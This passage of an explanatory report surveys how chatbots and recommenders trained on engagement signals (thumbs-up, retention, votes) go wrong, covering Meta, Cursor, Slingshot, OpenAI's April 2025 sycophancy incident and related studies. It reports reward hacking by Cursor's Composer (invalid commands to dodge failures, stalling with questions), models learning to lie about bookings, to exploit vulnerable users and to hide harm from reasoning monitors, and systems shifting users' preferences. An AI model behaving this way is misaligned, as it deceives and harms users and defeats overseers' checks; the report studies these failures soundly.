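Another Meta team decided against training directly on such reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated aim was engagement, which they measured by how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much the active users did (depth).

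The team trained small models to predict several reactions, including hearts, thumbs-up and whether a user would reply within ten minutes, but found these models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, so the thumbs-up predictor gave both high scores. Nie and colleagues compare this "ending bias" with the flattery that appeared in ChatGPT after OpenAI trained an April 2025 update partly on thumbs-up ratings. Users also gave a thumbs-up to a final answer but not to the clarifying question that had made it possible. The predictors also relied too much on how happy the user already was. Separate conversations could have caused the same weakness in the heart model.

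Meta used two of these predictors, the ones for replies and thumbs-up, only to help choose good examples for the characters' model to imitate. For reinforcement learning, it relied mainly on trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. In week-long live tests between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of the eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

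Version 12 was the exception. One reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Meta afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning that training had gone too far. Human annotators had supplied the main reward for this version, so replacing users' reactions with expert judgements does not by itself prevent reward hacking.

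### Training on what users do next

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, does train directly on live behaviour. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects reactions to its coding model, Composer, and can release an updated version every five hours. In a live test, the model's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in users' code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

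Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, such as a program for reading files. The model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it. It also put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

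Meta's chatbot asked too few questions and Cursor's asked too many, because neither reward accounted for what the user lost. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such reward hacks easier to catch than simulations do. That is plausible for code, where a programmer soon notices unfinished work, but a person chatting for company may not notice that a warm reply has replaced a useful one.

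A written complaint carries more information than a button press. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), also from Meta, describes a method that learns from users' conversation histories and from what they write in response to the model. The paper reports improvements over strong baselines, but on fixed data rather than in a continuously updated chatbot. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that using the content of users' follow-up messages helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

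### Optimising for tomorrow's visit

A single chatbot reply, like a single video in a feed, has little effect on whether somebody returns. Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, avoids this problem by changing the chatbot's written instructions instead of its parameters. In *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), AI agents analyse past conversations and draft new instructions. Clinicians review the drafts, and the company tests up to three of them on users for about 48 hours. It keeps the one that brings the most people back the next day, provided it passes safety checks.

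After eight rounds, the measured gains compounded to 29.4%. That figure is too high, because each round's winner won partly by luck. The researchers corrected for this by shrinking each result towards the average of all the versions tried, with the noisiest results shrinking most. The corrected gain was 13.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 22.7%. Slingshot kept no group of users on the original instructions, so it could not check the total directly.

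In the fourth round, instructions meant to make the chatbot, Ash, briefer raised the share of sycophantic messages, which flatter or agree with the user at the expense of honesty, from 2.7% to 13.8%. The instructions did well enough on retention to remain candidates, but the safety checks ruled them out. Telling Ash to be honest rather than agreeable also improved retention. That change won the fifth round, and its corrected gain of 2.6% was the largest of the eight.

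Zhu and colleagues accept that next-day retention is a proxy for the outcome they care about, which is whether people's symptoms improve. They defend it partly by citing an association between heavier use of Ash and greater improvement in depression. But people who are getting better may be more willing to keep using the app, and people who have recovered may have no reason to return.

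## ChatGPT's April 2025 update trained on thumbs-up ratings

Slingshot's safety checks ruled out its sycophantic instructions for Ash, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it updated ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the chatbot's written instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

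### What OpenAI established

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with reinforcement learning on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the chatbot used its memory of earlier conversations and included more recent data.

OpenAI was less certain how these changes had caused the flattery. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

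Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the effects of such changes can add up. In an invented example, the rewards put an honest reply to a bad business plan 0.20 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes favours the flattering reply by 0.08. The honest reply stays 0.12 ahead after any one change, but all three together put the flattering reply 0.04 ahead, so training makes flattery more likely.

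OpenAI did not publish the weight it gave the ratings. Nor did it compare the update with an otherwise identical one trained without them, a test Meta ran for heart reactions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that staff who examined the update reached a firmer conclusion, that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

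### How return rates affected the release

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had tested several versions on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH's answers validated users too readily and did too much to keep conversations going. Much of this comes from anonymous employees, but it fits OpenAI's own account, which says its A/B tests measure "usage patterns", among other things.

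Return rates therefore seem to have influenced which version OpenAI released, although there is no evidence that it used them as a training reward. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told the newspaper that OpenAI looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. YouTube made much the same argument for watch time in 2012.

The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and one of those was the March version that users now had again. In August OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating. Two months later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end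 of the year.

After the April update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up ratings.

### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how training on such ratings could affect a chatbot. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, on ratings from language models playing users. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from single replies labelled good or bad, which suits thumbs-up data because users rarely rate two answers to the same message. After each round of training,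 the researchers collected new conversations and ratings and trained the model again.

| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | A ticket, although the booking tool had failed | To lie that it had made the booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
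| Politics | Answers to questions that revealed their opinions | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some had descriptions suggesting they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging their harmful urges. The others seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while treating everyone else properly.

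Even a group this small can affect what the model learns. If the model warns everybody, 98% of users approve. If it encourages everybody, 2% approve. If it can tell the groups apart and gives each the response it rewards, everyone approves. Training therefore favours telling the groups apart however small the minority is, because exploiting that minority doesn't lower approval among the other users.

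#### Safeguards that failed or backfired

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was. These tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained therapy model scored the same as the original, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered its harmful replies.

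The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the model trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led to subtler manipulation. The model stopped giving false information about bookings and instead discouraged people from travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through.

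When Williams and colleagues had the therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always described harmful advice as good for the user. A company that monitors such reasoning for signs of bad intent could therefore miss the harmful advice.

The experiment shows what training can do when some users reward manipulation, but not how many real users would do so. The researchers wrote the prompts that made simulated users respond this way, and acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic because a harmful choice always led to a good experience. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons.

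### Gaining by changing the user

The therapy model exploited weaknesses its users already had, but a system rewarded over many interactions can also gain by changing what people want. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its audience more predictable, perhaps by driving away the users whose clicks are hardest to predict.

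A two-step example shows how the incentive works. Suppose a person would watch a cookery video for five minutes and a celebrity gossip video for three. Seeing one gossip video gets them interested in the people in it, so the next time they would watch gossip for nine minutes and cookery for only two. The last column below shows the value of both videos according to the person's original tastes.

| First video | Second video | Minutes watched | Value by original tastes |
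|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery | Cookery | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Cookery | Gossip | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Gossip | Cookery | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Gossip | Gossip | 3 + 9 = 12 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

A recommender rewarded only for the next video shows cookery first. One rewarded for both videos shows gossip twice, which gets the most viewing but is the worst choice judged by the person's original tastes.

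Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analysed a starker case, in which a system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy post gives a reward of −100 because the user dislikes it, and each later one gives 100. The total reward is zero after two steps and positive from the third. They also proved, for a fairly broad class of such problems, that if the changed user yields a higher average reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change.

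#### Why a shorter view is only a partial cure

Rewarding a system only for the next interaction removes the incentive in the cookery example, but it can create others. Clickbait gets an immediate click but reduces trust in the platform later, so only a system rewarded for longer-term results has an incentive to avoid it. OpenAI's promise to emphasise long-term satisfaction could likewise discourage flattery that users tire of, but it could also reward a chatbot for making people depend on its approval.

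Users also give a thumbs-up after reading the reply, so a chatbot rewarded for a single answer can increase its reward by using that answer to change the user's mind, without planning ahead. This is enough to explain how ratings could have encouraged flattery in April 2025, so the incident is not evidence that ChatGPT had learned to change its users over time.

Developers can also bring back a long-term incentive by accident. Krueger and colleagues trained several recommenders side by side, rewarding each only for its next prediction, and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. This selection favoured recommenders that had already changed their users in ways that raised their rewards, and users' interests shifted faster and further than without it. Choosing chatbot versions by daily return rates is similar, although a company compares far fewer versions. The researchers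 tried moving each recommender between groups of users so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in very simple tests but not in their simulated news feed.

#### Penalising changes in preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tried changing the reward instead, using simulated users whose preferences shifted depending on what they saw. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. But when recommendations were valued by users' original preferences, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the other scored 1.99.

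The researchers then added two terms to the long-term reward. One valued each recommendation by the user's original preferences, and the other by the preferences the user would have developed after seeing random content. In the cookery example, adding the first term alone reverses the choice, because gossip now scores 12 + 6 = 18 and cookery 10 + 10 = 20. In the simulation, the score by original preferences rose to 6.21, while engagement fell to 5.28. The researchers call this drop slight, but it leaves engagement 30% below the long-term recommender's score and lower than even the short-sighted one's. They had designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded.

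Some changes in taste are harmless. If the second kind of video were jazz, the same numbers could come from somebody learning to love it. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's past, present or possible preferences a system should serve. Each could either encourage influence the person might not want or make the system too cautious to be very useful.

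### What sycophantic answers do to people

In a randomised experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their past with either a sycophantic chatbot that took their side or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted their chatbot 6–9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

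In two more experiments by the same team, 1,605 people imagined being at fault in a conflict and read one reply. The effects on their judgement were larger, and did not depend on whether people were told the reply came from a human or an AI.

All three experiments compared approval with disapproval, so the difference between the groups may have arisen because criticism made people more apologetic, not because flattery made them less so. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because people often took its replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral comparison. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

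Ibrahim's team also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. Their satisfaction with real social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot. The difference is small, and they spent as much time with other people.

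#### When advice outweighs flattery

The results for practical decisions are more encouraging. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest, what share prices to forecast and whether to give money away. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, it moved people away from their leanings, narrowing the gap between the choices of those who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations.

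Extra sycophancy weakened this effect, but did not leave people further apart than having no chatbot. The chatbot's information apparently had more effect than its flattery, since the ordinary version also made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the results, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further towards their initial leanings. Someone choosing investments may have more to learn from a chatbot than someone describing a quarrel that only they witnessed.

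A sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a careful reasoner who does not realise that it is choosing evidence to please them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains this with a puzzle in which people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Suppose a user thinks the rule is equally likely to be "increasing even numbers" or "any increasing numbers", and the second is correct. A random example of the correct rule would contain only even numbers about one time in eight. If the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 to fit the user's guess of even numbers, the example is no evidence for that guess. But a user who believes the example was random should raise their confidence in the wrong rule from 50% to 89%.

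#### Whether people want more of it

Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed an ordinary chatbot less and considered it less useful when it was made more sycophantic.

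The starting point may explain the difference. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), nearly 400 people discussed policy or worked on emails with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. In separate tests where a user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

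Ordinary chatbots may therefore already be about as agreeable as most users want. If so, a company would gain little by adding flattery but lose approval by removing it. People rated the accurate version lower, and the final emails were of similar quality in all groups. But each version had only about 50 people per task, so the study could have missed modest differences.

### Ratings and lawsuits in late 2026

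AI companies use such ratings differently. Cursor trains directly on users' reactions, while Meta's character team keeps predicted ratings out of reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed how heavily it now weights thumbs-up ratings when training ChatGPT.

Courts may force OpenAI to disclose more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. One was Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI. He began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March, so the April update cannot explain those early conversations. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted.

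Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. Like the first phase of New Mexico's case against Meta, these claims concern what a company told the public about its product. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

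## Language models trained on popular posts

Meta and OpenAI trained their chatbots on users' reactions to the chatbots' own replies. Developers can instead use engagement to filter the text a model learns to imitate, keeping only what people liked. In that case, the votes were reactions to other people's writing, often cast years before the model was trained.

### Reddit votes as a filter

OpenAI used such a filter for GPT-2, a language model it released in 2019. Its researchers wanted a large and varied collection of text, but Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained too much gibberish, and sorting it by hand would have been very expensive. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they instead collected the pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (upvotes minus downvotes). This gave them 45 million links.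 After they removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, just over 8 million documents remained, totalling 40 gigabytes of text. They called the collection WebText.

The threshold was low, since a Reddit post starts with one point and needed only two more upvotes than downvotes to pass. The filter therefore removed unpopular links rather than selecting viral ones. The training text came from the linked pages, often full articles, and not from the Reddit posts that had earned the votes. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling tests, but Radford and colleagues did not train a second version on unfiltered text, so it is unclear how much filtering by votes helped. OpenWebText2, an open successor, applies the same minimum score to links posted up to April 2020 and contains 17.1 million documents.

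### Turning upvotes into preferences

Votes can also indicate which of two texts people prefer, which is the information a reward model needs. The *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums on subjects such as cooking, physics and legal advice. Both comments in a pair answer the same question, and a label marks the one Reddit users preferred.

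Raw scores are misleading for two reasons. Comments in a busy forum get more votes than equally good comments in a quiet one, so the dataset compares only comments under the same post. Early comments also get more votes because more people see them. The dataset therefore includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted no earlier than the other.

Suppose somebody asks how to rescue a salty soup. One answer appears at noon and gets 40 points, and another appears at three o'clock and gets 60. The second answer won despite its late start, so the pair goes into the dataset. If the noon answer had got 60 points and the later one 40, the difference might reflect only the extra three hours, and the dataset would leave the pair out. (One line of the documentation gives the time order backwards, but the description of the data fields confirms this rule.)

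The correction almost always prevents the first answer to a question from counting as the preferred one, even if it was the best. It also doesn't remove herding. Reddit displays scores publicly, and people are more likely to upvote a comment that already has a high score, so a small early lead can grow. The dataset's creators warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily more factual, since most comments cite no sources.

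A reward model trained on these pairs and on a second dataset picked the preferred Reddit comment 72.8% of the time. AdLlama's reward model scored about 57% on adverts, but two Reddit answers to one question probably differ more than two versions of the same advert. Later researchers also used forum votes. *WorldPM* (2025) paired answers to the same post on StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained language models on the Stanford pairs, then scored them with a reward model trained on the same dataset. A high score in such a test means that an answer resembles what Reddit users upvote, whether or not it is correct.

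### Short, popular posts from X

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), Xing, Hong and colleagues tested a much higher threshold and trained models on the popular posts themselves. "Brain rot" is slang for the mental decline that people blame on trivial online content. The researchers continued training four existing language models to predict the text of posts from X. One was a chat version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the other three were Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion.

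They defined junk in two ways. The first used engagement and length. Junk posts had a popularity above 500, based on reactions such as likes, reposts and replies, and were no more than about 30 tokens long. Control posts had no engagement and more than 100 tokens. The second used quality. A GPT model labelled posts as junk if they contained things like conspiracy theories, clickbait or boasts about exotic holidays, and as high quality if they were accurate or thoughtful. Three researchers labelled a sample to check the model's labels.

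Only 1.22 million tokens of control posts were available under the first definition, so the researchers sampled the same amount of junk. This took at least three times as many junk posts as control posts, so texts ended much more often in the junk training data. The researchers trained each model with three passes through its posts. They also mixed the two kinds of post, with junk making up 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the total.

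Training on raw posts made the models worse at following instructions, so the researchers then trained them on examples of instructions and answers. This raised Llama's score on a long-context test from 29.6 to 71.8 for the version trained on junk, and from 80.7 to 90.9 for the version trained on control posts.

The table below gives Llama's results for the engagement definition. The reasoning test consists of school science questions, with a prompt to think step by step. In the long-context tests, the model must find information in a text of about 4,000 tokens. For safety, GPT-4o rated the model's answers to harmful requests, and higher numbers mean more risk. The personality scores come from multiple-choice questions about what to do in everyday situations.

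| | Original | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Long context, all tasks | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Long context, tracking variables | 98.3 | 86.3 | 85.5 | 59.4 | 60.7 | 22.4 |
| Safety risk | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
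| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

More junk generally meant worse results, although training on 20% junk did hardly more harm than training on none. The psychopathy score is the most striking result and the hardest to interpret, because it rose from 2.2 to 39.7 when the model trained only on control posts but was lower when half the posts were junk.

These results are also for Llama, the most sensitive model. Training on junk instead of control posts lowered its reasoning score by 15 points, compared with 4 to 7 points for the three Qwen models. The two larger Qwen models had psychopathy scores of only 1.1 and 2.1 after training entirely on junk.

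Training on posts classed as junk for their low quality did less damage. Llama's reasoning score was 67.7 after training on low-quality posts and 76.6 after training on high-quality ones. The loss disappeared when high-quality posts made up a fifth of the mixture, with a score of 77.6.

### Skipped reasoning and attempts at repair

Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort Llama's wrong answers by type of mistake. After training on short, popular posts, Llama got 501 of 1,172 science questions wrong and gave no reasoning in about 375 of those answers. A version trained on short posts regardless of popularity got 402 wrong and gave no reasoning in about 120. The popularity of the posts therefore seems to have affected the types of mistakes Llama made as well as the number.

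The model trained on junk scored 14.9 points below the control when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, but only 4.6 points below when they didn't. Much of the gap may therefore have come from the model losing the habit of working through a problem, rather than losing knowledge of science.

When the model criticised its own answers, it made more errors than before. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini, it skipped reasoning about as rarely as the original model. But GPT-4o-mini could also point out factual and logical errors, so some of the improvement may have come from GPT-4o-mini's abilities.

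The researchers then increased the instruction training from 5,000 examples to 50,000, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk.

| Gap from the original model | Before extra training | After the best repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 20.0 points | 17.3 points |
| Long context | 22.9 points | 9.0 points |
| Safety risk | 27.4 points | 17.4 points |

Further training on clean web pages or on the control posts helped less. Xing and colleagues concluded that the damage was deeply embedded in the model. However, they used general-purpose instruction examples and did not try training the model specifically to reason again.

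In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) found that further training can restore a model's reasoning very quickly. He trained a Qwen model on a few hundred solutions to maths problems, showing it each one about eight times, until it solved about 95% of new problems. Ordinary instruction training then cut this to 86%, and harsher training cut it to 59% or less. Five updates on reasoning examples restored almost all of the lost accuracy, as did brief practice in the format of reasoning with almost no maths. Sheikh did not use social media posts, so the cause of the loss was different, but his result shows that a model can stop reasoning well without having lost the ability.

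### Popularity, length or ordinary tweets

The October 2026 revision of the brain rot paper includes tests that separate popularity from length and compare junk with other kinds of text. The table combines the results for Llama.

| Text used in continued training | Reasoning | Long context | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts, any popularity | 75.2 | 90.1 | 61.2 |
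| Short posts, any popularity | 65.2 | 73.2 | 89.8 |
| Posts with no engagement, any length | 70.7 | 83.9 | 64.8 |
| Popular posts, any length | 54.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Clean web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |

Training on popular posts lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points, compared with 10 for short posts. Short posts did more harm to long-context performance and accounted for most of the rise in safety risk. The paper gives one score for each condition and no range from repeated training runs, so differences of a few points could be chance.

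The model never saw how many likes a post had, so popularity can only have harmed it through something in the text. Popular posts differ from ignored ones in many ways, including the negative and hostile wording that attracts clicks and shares. In this collection, the short, popular posts were angrier and considerably more negative than the control posts. The control posts contained more duplicates, so repetition probably does not explain the harm. Researchers would have to match popular and unpopular posts for length, subject and tone to find out what caused it.

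Training on random posts also did a lot of damage. It lowered scores on the long-context tests by 13.3 points relative to the control, while training on short, popular posts lowered them by 18.7. Popular posts cannot be the main reason, because only 2.8% of posts in the collection had a popularity above 500. Brevity is a more likely cause, since about half had 30 tokens or fewer. Only 1.3% of posts exceeded 100 tokens, so the long control posts were unusual, and comparing junk with them produced a larger gap than comparing it with ordinary posts would have.

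Even training on clean web pages lowered the reasoning score by 10.6 points, as much as training on random posts did. About half of the 20-point loss after training on short, popular posts could therefore come from continuing to train a finished chatbot on raw text of any kind. The other half is the better estimate of the harm specific to these posts.

### How the experiment compares with real training

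Commercial models are often much larger than those in the main experiment. Xing and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Its score on the harder science questions, without step-by-step reasoning, fell from 57.8 to 52.7. The 8-billion-parameter model's score had fallen by a similar amount, from 47.5 to 41.6, so greater size gave little protection. But the test of the larger model had no control group, so the extra training itself could have caused some of the loss.

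The harm also depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. At a tenth of the usual rate, the gap in long-context scores between models trained on junk and control posts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3, but the models also learned less from the posts. At ten times the usual rate, the score fell to 11.6 with junk posts and to 40.3 even with control posts.

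Xing and colleagues used very little text for continued training. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), which studied how to update models' knowledge, used 6 to 40 billion tokens, roughly 5,000 to 33,000 times as many. That so few posts could do so much damage is worrying, but a developer would be unlikely to update a model on tweets alone. Xing and colleagues estimate that social media and other user-written text make up about 17% of The Pile, a public training dataset, and short, popular posts would be a much smaller share.

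No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), a Stanford study of low-quality text in ordinary training, reached a more reassuring result. The researchers trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered samples of Common Crawl, the archive that OpenAI had avoided for GPT-2. Filtered text gave better results when computing power was limited. But in the main comparison, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered text, after many passes through it. Some even improved when the researchers added web pages with the words in random order.

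Mohri and colleagues mainly measured how well the models predicted other text, not whether they reasoned step by step or refused harmful requests, so their findings do not contradict the brain rot experiment. The mix of training text could also explain the difference. Mohri and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn to tell junk from useful text when trained on both, but Xing's models, in the worst case, were trained only on junk posts in the stage just before their instruction training.

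Xing and colleagues recommend using engagement to screen text for continued training. On X, discarding every post above their popularity threshold would remove less than 3% of the text. This filter would probably prevent little of the harm they found from random posts, because most of the short posts would remain.
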